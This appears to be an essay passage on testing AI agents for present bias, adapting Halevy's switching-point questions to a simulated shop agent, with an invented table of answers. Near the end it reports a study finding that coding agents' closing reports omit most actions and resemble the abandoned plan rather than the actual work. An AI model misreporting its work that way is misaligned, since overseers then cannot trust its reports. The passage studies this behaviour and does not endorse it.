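The gap was still there in the final round, when no later consequences remained to consider, so it isn't due to discounting or poor planning. The agents' choices weren't arbitrary either, since a behavioural model fitted to one game usually predicted their actions in another at least as well as the assumption that they followed their instructions perfectly.

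The result from Abels and colleagues shows that a preference measured through isolated questions can be a poor guide to action. Their questionnaires didn't measure time preferences, so the result doesn't show that single-session discount rates fail in the same way. Their method for the games also shows how hard it is to infer discounting from behaviour. It fits a discount factor alongside the chance of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and two kinds of random error. An agent that contributes little to a shared fund may discount the later benefits, fail to think about them, or not care about its partner. An estimate that leaves out the other explanations may attribute their effects to discounting.

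### Halevy's questions for an agent

Halevy's three switching points can be adapted to separate these causes. Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop and a supplier owes it a refund. The tester finds the smallest refund a week later that the agent would accept in place of 100 dollars:

- **x₁**, asked on day 0: 100 dollars now, or more on day 7.
- **x₂**, asked on day 0: 100 dollars on day 28, or more on day 35.
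- **x₃**, asked on day 28, after the agent has run the shop for four weeks: the same two refunds as in x₂.
- **x₄**, asked in a fresh session that states the same date and the same facts about the shop, but leaves out the record of what the agent did: the same two refunds again.

The change in the agent's answer then splits into three parts:

x₃ − x₂ = (x₃ − x₄) + (x₄ − x₁) + (x₁ − x₂).

The term x₃ − x₄ is the effect of the record, x₄ − x₁ is the effect of the new date and new facts, and x₁ − x₂ is the static reversal. The table gives invented answers for four agents.

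| What happened | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias broke the plan | 106 | 102 | 106 | 106 |
| The record made the agent hasty | 102 | 102 | 106 | 102 |
| The record held a present-biased agent to its plan | 106 | 102 | 102 | 106 |
| The shop ran short of cash | 102 | 102 | 106 | 106 |

If the tester asked only x₂ and x₃, the present-biased agent, the hasty agent and the agent short of cash would look identical, and the tester would miss the present bias in the agent that kept its plan. To handle the cash shortage, the tester can also ask on day 0 what the agent would want on day 28 if the shop ran short of cash. If the answer is 106, the agent has kept its plan.

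Parts of this test are easier to run on software than they were for Halevy. A tester can copy the session, ask the copy the question and then discard the copy, so that an early answer can't influence a later one. The tester can also write the day-0 choice into the agent's notes, to see whether having the plan written down helps the agent keep to it.

Noise is a bigger problem than it was with students. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the two small Qwen models' discount rates varied greatly from trial to trial, and that their switching points often differed from the theoretical ones by a factor of 100 or more. A difference of four dollars would be meaningless for such a model, so the tester would first have to repeat each question many times, in both orders, and check that the answers settle around one amount. Copies of a single session show only how much the answers vary given one record.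 Since runs from identical starts can diverge, the tester would also need many separate four-week runs.

Another control would replace the agent's record with unrelated text of the same length and keep the stated date. If x₃ still stayed at 106 for the agent that the record seemed to make hasty, the cause would be the length of the text rather than the agent's past actions.

The refund should be a real decision within the task, with money that the shop can spend, because answers to isolated questions may not predict what an agent does. The tester should score the agent's actions, not its account of them. In the simulated fund, the goals that agents stated at the end mostly agreed with their measured drift, but summaries of finished work are less reliable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that an agent's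 closing report mentioned about one action in eleven. The further the work had departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.
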